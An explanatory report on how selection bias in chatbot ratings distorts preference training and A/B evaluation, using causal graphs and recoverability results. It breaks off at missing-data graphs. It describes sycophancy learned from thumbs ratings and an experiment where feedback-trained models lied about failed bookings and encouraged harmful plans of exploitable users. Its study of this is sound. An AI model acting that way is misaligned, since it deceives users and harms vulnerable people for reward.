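# Selection bias in user feedback for preference training, and how causal graphs show whether it can be corrected

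## Logged feedback, preference training and causal graphs

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases in a sample differ systematically from the cases an analyst wants to learn about. It affects user feedback on AI chatbots because users choose whether to rate an answer. A chatbot's operator wants to know how satisfied users are with its answers, but most users rarely press the rating buttons. Whether they do may depend on what the chatbot wrote, what sort of person is reading, and how pleased or annoyed that person is. The users who give ratings may therefore differ considerably from those who don't, so their ratings may not reflect how satisfied users are overall.

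Operators train language models on such ratings and also use them to decide which of two models is better. Whether the ratings are suitable for these uses depends on why people rate. A causal graph is a way to write down an explanation of why they do and work out its consequences. It is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable.

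### From ratings to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for adjusting a language model to what people like, begins with judgements of the model's responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides these into ratings, which score a single response, and rankings, which order several responses to the same prompt. A thumbs-up is a rating, and a choice between two answers shown side by side, called a pairwise vote, is the smallest possible ranking. Professional annotators produce much of this data under contract, but chat applications also collect both kinds from ordinary users. Some operators train on this user feedback, while others use it only for evaluation.

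Nobody can ask a human about each of the millions of responses that a model writes during training, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how much users like a response. For pairwise votes the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that response a beats response a′ for prompt x:

P(a beats a′ | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

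Here r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that make the votes in the data most probable. Only differences in score matter, so adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes none of the probabilities (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*). With single ratings there is no second response to compare, so developers usually train a classifier to predict the chance of a thumbs-up.

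The last step is policy optimisation. A policy, written π, is the rule that gives each possible response a probability for a given prompt. Here the policy is the language model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop for ChatGPT, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

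Two projects at Meta show how user reactions enter this loop. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. About one message in a thousand receives a heart. Each of the million training examples contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. The team raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%, fitted a reward model, and optimised a Llama model against it alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the baseline. Heavy optimisation also taught the model to sign off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers the AI characters on Instagram,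 WhatsApp and Messenger, instead based its main reward on annotators' pairwise votes, because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. The team tried five user signals and kept two for selecting training data: the thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

The loop can be fast. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, converts user interactions into reward signals and produces a new version of its model every five hours. The loop can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of GPT-4o, and the update was so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI believes several changes together weakened the main reward signal and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

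### What the log holds, and what its owner wants to know

Five variables describe each conversation. X is the prompt, including any earlier turns, and A is the response. U is the user's traits, such as expertise, patience, mood, country and habits. R is satisfaction, the verdict the user would give if asked, with 1 for satisfied and 0 for dissatisfied. S is the rating indicator, 1 if the user rated and 0 if not. R exists for every conversation, but the log shows it only when S = 1.

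| | Rated conversation | Unrated conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt X | in the log | in the log |
| Response A | in the log | in the log |
| User traits U | partly in the log | partly in the log |
| Rating indicator S | 1 | 0 |
| Satisfaction R | in the log | missing |

Signals that only run one way, such as hearts or copying a response to the clipboard, provide less information than a thumbs-up and thumbs-down pair. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write such a signal as a product, R × S in this report's notation, because a copy appears only if the user is satisfied (R) and is also disposed to act on it (S). A missing copy may come from a satisfied user who never copies anything, a dissatisfied user who would have copied a better answer, or a dissatisfied user who would not have copied either way. They contrast factual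 questions, where people copy good answers into their notes, with open-ended chat, where people rarely copy anything, however much they enjoy it.

A reward model that counts no reaction as 0 therefore predicts reactions. The share of responses that get a heart is roughly the share that satisfy users multiplied by the share of satisfied users who react. The 28% gain could come from either factor, and affectionate farewells seem likely to raise the second. Han and colleagues acknowledge that hearts are a proxy for satisfaction. They also report that their reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the live heart rate across ten versions of the chatbot. That is good evidence that the reward model predicts hearts, but it doesn't show how well hearts track satisfaction. They support that link with a correlation between hearts and user retention.

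What an operator deciding between two models needs is the effect of the switch on everyone. Let each user contribute one conversation, to keep the bookkeeping simple. The average satisfaction under policy π is then

V(π) = Σ P(x, u) · π(a | x) · P(R = 1 | x, a, u),

summed over all prompts x, user traits u and responses a. The first factor is the share of all users who have traits u and send prompt x, the second is the chance that the policy answers with a, and the third is the chance that such a user would be satisfied with that answer. U here has to include every trait that bears on satisfaction, recorded or not. The target quantity is the change from replacing π by π′:

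Δ = V(π′) − V(π).

If 70% of users are satisfied now and 75% would be after the switch, Δ is 0.05. The definition assumes that the users and their prompts stay the same, although a better model may attract new users and harder questions. P(x, u) includes both silent and vocal users, but the obvious estimate of Δ, the share of thumbs-up under π′ minus the share under π, includes only the vocal ones.

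### Reading independence off a graph

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one gives you no information about the other. Conditioning on a variable means filtering the data by its value, for example by looking only at dissatisfied users. Filtering can remove dependence or create it, and the d-separation rule (the d is for "directional") predicts which will happen. The rule builds on three small patterns, which *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) explains one at a time.

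In a **chain**, A → R → S, the arrows all point the same way. Suppose the response (A) affects satisfaction (R), satisfaction affects whether the user rates (S), and no other paths connect them. Response and rating are then dependent, because bad answers annoy users and annoyed users are more likely to rate. Conditioning on the middle variable closes the chain and removes this dependence. Among dissatisfied users, for example, the response has no further effect on who rates, because it affects rating only through satisfaction.

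In a **fork**, one variable influences two others. Hot days bring more ice cream sales and more violent crime, so the two rise and fall together, but the link disappears among days of equal temperature. Prompts can do the same in a chat log (A ← X → R). If hard questions draw long answers and also leave people dissatisfied, long answers will correlate with dissatisfaction even if nobody minds the length. Conditioning on the prompt removes the correlation that the fork creates.

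A **collider** is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, and it behaves in the opposite way. The same textbook gives the example of a college that awards scholarships to students with musical talent or top grades. In a version with invented numbers, 100 of the college's 1,000 students are musical and 100 have top grades. The two traits are unrelated, so 10 students have both. Everyone with at least one of the traits gets a scholarship, so there are 190 scholars.

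| Group | Musical students with top grades | Unmusical students with top grades |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 students | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| The 190 scholars | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 90 (100%) |
| The 280 guests at a dinner | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |

Across the whole college, musical talent is unrelated to grades. Among scholarship holders, a student without musical talent must have top grades, because every scholarship requires at least one of the two. Neither trait influences the other and they have no common cause, so the link comes only from selecting scholarship holders. A collider such as scholarship status blocks a path by default, and conditioning on it opens the path.

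The last row of the table shows the effect of selecting on a descendant of the collider, meaning any variable that can be reached from the collider by following the arrows. The college invites all the scholars to a dinner and fills 90 more seats by lottery from the other 810 students. Looking only at the dinner guests partly selects for scholarships, so the link still appears among them, but it is weaker than among the scholars alone.

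Larger graphs combine these patterns. A path between two variables is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. Filtering on a set of variables Z closes a path if at least one of the following is true:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

If every path between two variables is closed given a set of variables Z, then Z d-separates them, and they are independent given Z regardless of the strength or shape of the influences. If even one path is open, they are almost certainly dependent, except in numerical coincidences such as two effects cancelling exactly. The same rules cover unrecorded common causes. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a short tutorial from Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, draws an unrecorded common cause as a two-headed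 arrow and treats each head like any other arrowhead.

If we add user traits U to the chain above, with arrows to both R and S because impatient people like fewer answers and press more buttons, then the response predicts who rates even among dissatisfied users. Filtering on R closes the path A → R → S, where R is the middle of a chain, but opens the path A → R ← U → S, where R is a collider. A user who got an excellent answer and is still dissatisfied is probably impatient, and impatient users rate more. Filtering on U as well closes the second path at its fork and restores the independence between the response and who rates. Since a variable can be a collider on one path and the middle of a chain on another, its role has to be checked on each path.

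All of this depends on the graph having the right arrows. The missing arrows are the ones that need justification, because leaving an arrow out assumes there is no direct influence, while including one only allows for an influence, which may turn out to be weak.

### Rated conversations are a filtered sample

An analyst who computes the share of thumbs-up, or fits a reward model to thumbs, uses only the rows with S = 1. This conditions on S even if the analyst never wrote a filter, because users chose which responses to rate. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) represents entry into the sample as its own node in the graph and describes two ways selection distorts the relation between an action and its outcome.

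S, which marks whether a user leaves a rating, may be a collider, with arrows from both the response A and satisfaction R (A → S ← R). For example, two styles of answer might each satisfy 800 users in 1,000. With the plain style, 5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, which gives 40 thumbs up and 40 down. The other style ends with a warm request for feedback, which raises the rate among satisfied users to 20% and leaves the rate among dissatisfied users unchanged. This gives 160 thumbs up and 40 down, so approval rises from 50% to 80% even though both styles satisfy the same number of users.

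The other distortion can occur without an arrow from the response to the rating. Suppose only satisfaction directly affects whether a user rates. The response and the user's mood are both among the causes of satisfaction, so R is a collider and S is its descendant. Filtering on S then has the same effect as in the dinner example. If mostly annoyed people rate, users in a bad mood are over-represented among the raters, usually to a different degree for good answers than for bad ones, and the approval gap between the two can come out too wide or too narrow. For example, if dissatisfied users rate six times as often as satisfied ones, two answers that satisfy 90% and 93% of all users get 60% and 69% approval from raters, which widens the gap from 3 points to about 9. Two answers that satisfy 20% and 50% get 4% and 14%, which narrows the gap from 30 points to about 10.

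### Confounding, and what more data can do

Confounding also produces misleading correlations between responses and satisfaction, but it does so through a common cause, something that influences both which response a user sees and how satisfied the user is. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than laypeople do. Even if every user rated every answer, a reward model trained on the experts' judgements may predict that jargon pleases everybody. Selection bias can occur without a common cause, as with the two styles of answer above.

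The standard remedy for confounding is randomisation. In an A/B test, the operator assigns users to models at random, so no trait of the user can influence which model answers. But randomisation leaves the arrows into S in place, and Bareinboim and colleagues note that it therefore doesn't remove selection bias. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses to compare models in A/B tests. Random assignment makes the two groups of users in such a test comparable, but the users who leave ratings in one group may still differ from those who do so in the other.

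Selection bias alone may not explain the sycophancy episode, though. The users who gave no rating might have enjoyed the flattery just as much. In that case, R itself is a poor guide to what is good for people, and even a perfect correction for who rates would not fix the problem.

Collecting more feedback reduces random error but does not by itself remove selection bias. With 100 ratings, 60 of them positive, the share of positive ratings has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With a million ratings and the same share positive, the standard error is about 0.05 percentage points. But this is a more precise estimate of the share among raters, which may differ from the share among all users. A quantity such as the share among all users is identifiable, or recoverable, if unlimited data of the kind available, together with the assumptions, would determine it uniquely.

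One can show that a quantity is not identifiable by constructing two situations that produce the same data but differ in that quantity. Bareinboim and colleagues use this method as a step toward their theorem, which relates recoverability to d-separation. The method also works for Δ. Suppose policies π and π′ each answer 1,000 randomly assigned users. Policy π receives 60 thumbs up and 40 down, and π′ receives 62 up and 28 down. Here are three possible explanations for these counts.

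| Who rates | Satisfied under π | Satisfied under π′ | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often | 600 | 689 | +0.089 |
| Dissatisfied users rate six times as often, under both policies | 900 | 930 | +0.030 |
| Dissatisfied users rate six times as often under π, but only about two and a half times as often under π′ | 900 | 850 | −0.050 |

All three accounts reproduce the log exactly, including the number of silent users. In the last one, the new model is worse but looks better because it has made unhappy users less inclined to complain. All three would still fit if every count were a thousand times larger. Knowing how satisfaction affects whether users leave a rating could decide between them, but the log does not contain that information.

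## Who rates, and how far their ratings stray from everyone's

A log alone can't show how satisfaction affects rating, so analysts have to rely on knowledge of the setting, as Wang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025). The most direct way to get that knowledge is to have the same people rate both items they chose and items assigned to them at random. The cleanest study of this kind is twenty years old and concerns music.

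### Songs people chose and songs they were given

LaunchCast was Yahoo's internet radio service. Listeners could give the current song one to five stars, and the service used those ratings to choose what to play next. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) reports a study that Marlin, Zemel and colleagues ran among its American users in August and September 2006. Each participant rated ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000, and could listen to a thirty-second clip of each. The researchers then looked up the ratings that participants had already given to songs from that set during ordinary listening. Of the 35,786 participants, they kept the 5,400 who had at least ten such ratings for the main analysis.

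Most assigned songs got low marks, and four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among them than among the songs people had chosen to rate. For every song, the team compared the two distributions of ratings using a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The median song had a divergence of 0.875 bits, so a few unusual songs don't explain the gap. A coin that lands heads 69% of the time and one that lands heads 31% of the time differ by roughly the same amount.

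Part of this gap arises because listeners steered their stations toward music they liked, which gave them more chances to rate songs they liked. The rest comes from the decision to rate a song that is already playing, and only that part corresponds to the rating indicator S in a chat log. We can't tell from the two distributions how large each part is, but the study also asked listeners directly about the decision to rate.

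| Opinion of the song | Rate it very often | Rate it often | Rate it less often or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 77.6% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Don't like | 64.2% | 22.5% | 13.3% |
| Neutral | 36.5% | 26.8% | 36.7% |
| Like | 72.6% | 25.3% | 2.1% |
| Love | 93.9% | 5.5% | 0.6% |

About 65% of the listeners also said that their preferences affect whether they rate. Statisticians call ratings like these missing not at random, meaning that the chance that a rating is missing depends on the rating itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. Marlin and colleagues note that the gap between the two distributions doesn't prove this by itself, because a richer model of listeners' tastes might account for who rated what. They base their conclusion on the ratings and the survey together.

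People don't always report their own habits accurately, and these users were already keen raters, so the percentages are probably too high for listeners in general. The comparison varies the songs but not the users, so it shows which songs a given person rates. Because all the users were keen raters, it can't show how people who rate differ from people who never do, and a chat log is subject to both kinds of selection.

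The way the product worked is a plausible cause of the dip in the middle of the table. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, point out that rating was a listener's only control over the music, so listeners had reason to rate songs they loved or hated, but not songs they felt indifferent about. They expect some such bias wherever users choose what to rate, but its shape should depend on what rating does for the user. On YouTube in 2009, about 90% of ratings were the maximum five stars. Chatbot users have different incentives. Someone who dislikes an answer can rephrase the question without rating the answer, and a thumbs-up usually changes nothing that the user can see. The Yahoo result is therefore good evidence that opinion drives rating, but it is a poor guide to which opinions a chatbot's ratings over-represent.

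An operator who tests a model on ratings held back from the same log won't notice any of this. Marlin and colleagues imagine a site whose users rate only the items they would give five stars. A model trained on those ratings predicts five stars for everything and makes no errors on the held-back ratings, even if users would give every unrated item one star.

Yahoo released the data, and *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) used the assigned songs to show that predictions improve when a model explicitly includes the choice to rate. Later data sets use the same design. For Coat, 290 crowd workers each rated 24 coats they chose and 16 that researchers picked at random from 300. *KuaiRand* (2022) adds a log from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which showed users some videos at random. Random exposure keeps selection out of what people see,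 but they still decide whether to react, so it removes less of the selection than Yahoo's survey, where people rated every song they were assigned.

These random samples have only 10 assigned items per user at Yahoo and 16 in Coat, which makes evaluations based on them noisy, according to *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023). Researchers still rely on them. For example, *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) uses both as its unbiased tests.

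### How often people rate chatbots, and about what

How often users rate a language model's messages varies widely with the interface. The Meta AI heart is at the low end, at about one message in a thousand. To leave one, a user has to press and hold the message and then pick the heart.

Feedback rates are at the high end on compar:IA, a French government site where anyone can put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. By February 2026 it had gathered more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). That is about four votes for every ten prompts, but the share of conversations with a vote is probably higher, because a conversation may contain several prompts and gets only one overall vote. Voting is optional and unpaid, but users are rewarded with the models' names, which the site reveals only after they give feedback.

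A high response rate among visitors doesn't make the visitors typical. Schools and universities use compar:IA heavily, and science and education account for 32% of its prompts. In 2026 the team expected more than 1.5 million students to arrive through a single online course. Termignon and colleagues name self-selection as a limit of the site's model rankings, which they call "indicative rather than definitive". The site has no accounts, so they can't compare voters in detail with the general public, or even with visitors who leave without voting.

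Han and colleagues found that Meta's hearts were concentrated in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a conversation. A reward model fitted to the hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal, and trying to filter such cases out of the training data barely helped. The team doesn't break down the people who leave hearts by age, expertise or temperament, so which users are over-represented is largely a guess.

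In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), two researchers at Cisco, report that 34% of the ratings in one live chatbot system were positive, compared with an estimated 83% for all conversations. They also mention response rates of 0.5% to 5% in live systems, and say that some topics attract 10 to 30 times as many ratings per conversation as others.

These numbers have a weak source. Morandi and Viswanathan took them from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a defensive publication, which is a document that inventors put on record so that nobody else can patent the idea. Its public abstract contains no figures, and Morandi co-wrote both it and the paper that cites it. Morandi and Viswanathan don't name the system or say how many ratings it received.

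The 83% is also an estimate, not a measurement. The filing's core method, as Morandi and Viswanathan describe it, sorts conversations by topic, takes the share of positive ratings within each topic, and averages those shares, weighted by how common each topic is. This gives the right answer only if satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often within each topic. In a simulation where they did not, the method's estimate was 26 percentage points too low.

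For both figures to hold, dissatisfied users would have to be more than nine times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. Suppose 8,300 of 10,000 users are satisfied and 1% of those rate, which gives 83 thumbs up. For these to make up 34% of all ratings, there must be about 161 thumbs down, so about 9.5% of the 1,700 dissatisfied users must have rated. That could happen if the topics with the worst answers also attract the most ratings. It is believable that dissatisfied users of a work tool rate more often, since people mostly use the buttons when something breaks, but the estimated size of the gap isn't reliable enough to plan around.

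### The GPT-4o episode

In their own documents from 2025 and 2026, Meta, Cursor and OpenAI describe training on user feedback. The best-known case of this going wrong is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. Offline tests had looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' response. By late Sunday it was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about a day.

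OpenAI's two accounts describe the role of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differently. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the rollback, presents them as a regular part of how the company teaches its models. The longer post of 2 May says the reward based on these ratings was added in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took this to be the first time the company had used such a reward, and said that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for instance to select examples.

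Flattered users may have been more likely than others to press thumbs-up, but selection may also have played no part. If users who gave no rating enjoyed the flattery too, a poll of all users would also have favoured the new model. OpenAI's diagnosis is closer to this second explanation. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which changes what users are asked but not necessarily which users answer.

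The A/B tests also tracked usage patterns, which cover people who never rate anything. If usage looked as good as the thumbs ratings, selection alone would be an unlikely explanation. But OpenAI describes the tests as positive without giving results for each measure, and neither post includes a response rate or a comparison of raters with silent users. The episode is evidence that a reward based on thumbs ratings can help push a model in a bad direction, but it doesn't show who gives those ratings.

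One of the remedies OpenAI planned, an opt-in testing phase for users interested in giving direct feedback before a launch, could add more selection. These users may well catch problems that automatic tests miss, but they choose both whether to join and whether to comment.

### Experiments that train on user feedback

Experiments can show more than a post-mortem because the researchers control what the model learns from. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on feedback from users simulated by other language models. Their training method needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, much like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see this. Users gave bad marks when the chatbot admitted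 the error, so over a few rounds of training it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users brought personal problems to a therapy chatbot. The team made only some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful plans. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. Extra safety training and filtering by a second model helped in some settings and backfired in others.

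The experiment varies what users reward but doesn't model users choosing whether to rate. If the gameable 2% rated five times as often as other users, they would supply about 9% of the ratings, and correcting for who rates would bring their weight back down to 2%. In the simulation, though, 2% was already enough for the policy to learn to exploit them. Weighting every user correctly gives the right average satisfaction, but a policy trained on that satisfaction can still learn to exploit a few people.

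In Meta's experiment with hearts, which used real users, the decision to react clearly mattered. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart in the training data. The share of messages containing the word then rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8% in the version that weighted hearts most heavily. That version also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The farewells show a model learning when people react, but they can't account for much of that version's 28% gain in hearts. If messages containing "bye" still received hearts at twice the average rate, the extra ones would increase hearts by only about 2%.

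Most of the gain must have come from something else, and Han and colleagues suspect the more cheerful tone. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where hearts were already common, so it may still reflect readiness to react rather than satisfaction. Over the same range of training weights, scores from a separate reward model based on expert annotators' judgements of helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the most heavily weighted one, so it is not clear that the majority of users, who don't react, benefited.

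The best argument for hearts as a measure of satisfaction is that people who give them are more likely to come back. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference went with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it could not adjust for temperament. An enthusiastic person may both give hearts and return, whatever the quality of the answers. In a causal graph, this is a fork, with a user trait as the common cause of giving hearts and returning.

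### When the rating itself is off

The problem so far has been missing ratings, but a submitted rating can also misstate the user's verdict, and both problems can produce the same approval rate. Suppose 750 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 10% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied ones rate honestly, and the rest don't rate, the log holds 75 thumbs up and 50 down, or 60% approval. Now suppose instead that everybody rates, but one satisfied user in five presses thumbs-down out of anger at something else, such as a slow connection. The log then holds 600 thumbs up and 400 down, again 60%. Persuading the silent users to rate would correct the first log but not the second, because everyone in the second has already rated.

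People can also misreport on purpose. Williams and colleagues mention users who rate strategically to steer a model toward harmful behaviour. A LaunchCast listener could have given a decent song one star to hear it less often.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that sustained stress could shift the preferences of paid annotators, such as those who also label disturbing material. Random shifts would average out over many labels, but if shared working conditions push most annotators the same way, the reward model will learn the shift however many labels are collected. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no measured effect.

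Whether a passing mood counts as distortion depends on what the developer wants to measure. R is the user's own verdict, even when the user is irritable, so a bad mood that lowers R belongs among the user traits U. It counts as distortion only if the developer wants to know what the same person would think on an ordinary day.

The Yahoo study allows a rare check on why the two distributions of ratings differed. Among all 35,786 participants, there were about 1,700 cases in which a listener had rated a song in normal use and then happened to draw the same song in the survey. The two ratings agreed well. Listeners seem to have used the stars in much the same way in both settings, so the difference came mainly from which songs they had heard and chosen to rate.

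## The d-separation test on the rating graph

Most LaunchCast listeners said that their preferences affect whether they rate a song. An analyst who suspects the same of chatbot users can draw an arrow from satisfaction (R) to the rating indicator (S), then use a rule that Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2014 to work out how that arrow affects the estimates.

### The theorem and its proof

According to the theorem, when the analyst has data only on selected cases, the probability of an outcome given a treatment is recoverable if and only if the treatment d-separates the outcome from selection. "Recoverable" means that any two probability models that fit the graph and produce the same selected data also agree on this probability.

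In a chat log, the treatment is the response A to a prompt X, the outcome is satisfaction R, and the selection variable S indicates whether the conversation was rated. So P(r | x, a) is recoverable from rated conversations alone if and only if X and A d-separate R from S.

The "if" half is easy to see. If X and A separate R from S, then among conversations with the same prompt and response, the people who rate are exactly as satisfied as the people who don't. The share of thumbs-up among the raters is therefore the right answer:

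P(r | x, a) = P(r | x, a, S = 1).

The "only if" half is much stronger. If the test fails, no method can recover the probability from rated conversations, however many there are, unless the analyst adds assumptions that aren't in the graph. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) describes this half as the less obvious one. Failed separation tests are often less conclusive. For example, the backdoor criterion, a standard check of whether adjusting for certain variables removes confounding, can fail even though a different formula still recovers the effect.

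The proof constructs two models that have different satisfaction rates but produce the same ratio of ratings. Suppose R points to S. In the first model, half of all users are satisfied, satisfied users rate 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users rate 8% of the time. In the second, one user in nine (11%) is satisfied and people rate at random. Both models produce one thumbs-up for every eight thumbs-down, and both fit the same graph because an arrow allows an influence without requiring one.

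Bareinboim and colleagues use the same construction for every graph that fails the test. They start with a model that uses all the arrows into S, then build a second model without those arrows, in which the whole population looks like the selected cases in the first. The rest of the proof shows that the two models can give different results whether the open path between R and S is a direct arrow, a longer chain, a common cause, or a collider opened by conditioning on the treatment.

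### Two worlds with the same log

The theorem assumes that the analyst knows nothing about the omitted cases. A chatbot's operator knows more, including how many conversations nobody rated. This extra knowledge doesn't always help, as the following two scenarios show.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80% | 33.3% |
| Satisfied users who rate | 1% | 2.4% |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 8% | 2.4% |
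| Conversations with a thumbs-up | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Conversations with a thumbs-down | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unrated conversations | 97.6% | 97.6% |

In both worlds, a million conversations produce about 8,000 thumbs up, 16,000 thumbs down and 976,000 unrated conversations, so a third of the ratings are positive. That equals the true share of satisfied users in World 2 but is 47 percentage points too low in World 1.

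Morandi and Viswanathan explain the problem by counting equations. There are three unknowns: the share of users who are satisfied, and the rating rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The log contains only two independent numbers, the shares of thumbs up and thumbs down, since the unrated share is whatever remains.

Checking how well a model fits the log doesn't help either. In leave-one-out tests on the simulated ratings, the topic-averaging method, whose estimate was 26 points too low, predicted the rating counts about as well as a model whose estimate was off by only 8 points.

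### What unrated conversations add

Unrated conversations are more useful when the log also records something that explains who rates. Let C be any recorded variables other than the prompt and the response, such as the user's subscription plan, country or language. The log contains C for all users, even those who never rate. Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, distinguish this situation, where only the outcome is missing for unselected cases, from one where the analyst must find a separate, unbiased dataset. Hünermund and Bareinboim describe the same situation in James Heckman's study of women's earnings, where wages were available only for women in paid work, but education, household assets and number of children were also known for the others.

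For such data, Bareinboim and colleagues give a second result. If X, A and C together d-separate R from S, then

P(r | x, a) = Σ_c P(r | x, a, c, S = 1) · P(c | x, a).

The overall probability of satisfaction is always the average of the probabilities within groups of users who share a value of c, weighted by group size. The separation lets the analyst measure satisfaction within each group from its raters alone, which gives the formula. The group sizes, P(c | x, a), come from all conversations, rated or not.

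For example, suppose 10,000 conversations have the same prompt and response, and paying subscribers are both harder to please and more likely to rate.

| | Subscribers | Free users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
| Satisfied | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Share who rate | 9% | 1% | 3% |
| Thumbs up | 135 | 60 | 195 |
| Thumbs down | 90 | 15 | 105 |
| Approval among raters | 60% | 80% | 65% |

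The raw approval rate is 65%, because subscribers give three quarters of the ratings but have only a quarter of the conversations. The formula gives the correct rate, 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 80% = 75%. An analyst with only the 300 rated conversations couldn't calculate this, because those rows don't show subscribers' share of all conversations.

Bareinboim and colleagues show that an analyst with dozens of recorded variables can run one test instead of trying every combination as C. The test uses every recorded variable that is a direct or indirect cause of the prompt, the response, satisfaction or rating. If that whole set, together with X and A, doesn't separate R from S, no other set of recorded variables will separate them.

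### Which half of the theorem carries over

The "if" half of the 2014 theorem applies unchanged to a log that includes unrated conversations, because an analyst with more data can still calculate anything that the rated conversations alone allow. The analyst can now also use C in the test.

The proof of the "only if" half uses pairs of models that agree on rated conversations, but those models may disagree about unrated ones, in which case the full log distinguishes them. In the subscription example, the 300 ratings are consistent with a population in which 75% of users are subscribers and 65% are satisfied. The unrated conversations rule this out, because they show that only 25% of users are subscribers. So when the full log is available, failing the test with X and A alone does not prove that the bias cannot be corrected.

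A failed test doesn't prove that the log is useless, even when the test includes every recorded variable. Bareinboim and colleagues say they have not shown that the formula's condition is necessary. According to Hünermund and Bareinboim, later work found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for corrections of this averaging kind, but other methods may still work. To prove that the question can't be answered from a full log, one needs two worlds that also match on the unrated conversations, as Worlds 1 and 2 do.

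Such proofs can be hard to find when several variables have missing values. Zhang, Dashti and colleagues (2023), in *Recoverability and Estimation of Causal Effects under Typical Multivariable Missingness Mechanisms*, examined ten graphs typical of epidemiology, in which the treatment, the outcome and some confounders may all be missing. The average effect of treatment was recoverable in three graphs and not recoverable in five. For the other two, in which the outcome influences whether it is missing, they could only conjecture that the effect was not recoverable.

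### Missing-data graphs

We can treat unrated conversations as rows with a missing rating rather than as absent rows. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2019) does this by adding an indicator R to the graph for each variable with missing values. R is 0 when the variable is observed, so R = 0 in that paper corresponds to S = 1 here.

Mohan and Pearl's graphs make it easy to identify the three standard categories of missing data, which the statistician Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. Their example is a school survey that records age, gender and obesity, in which some students don't report their weight.

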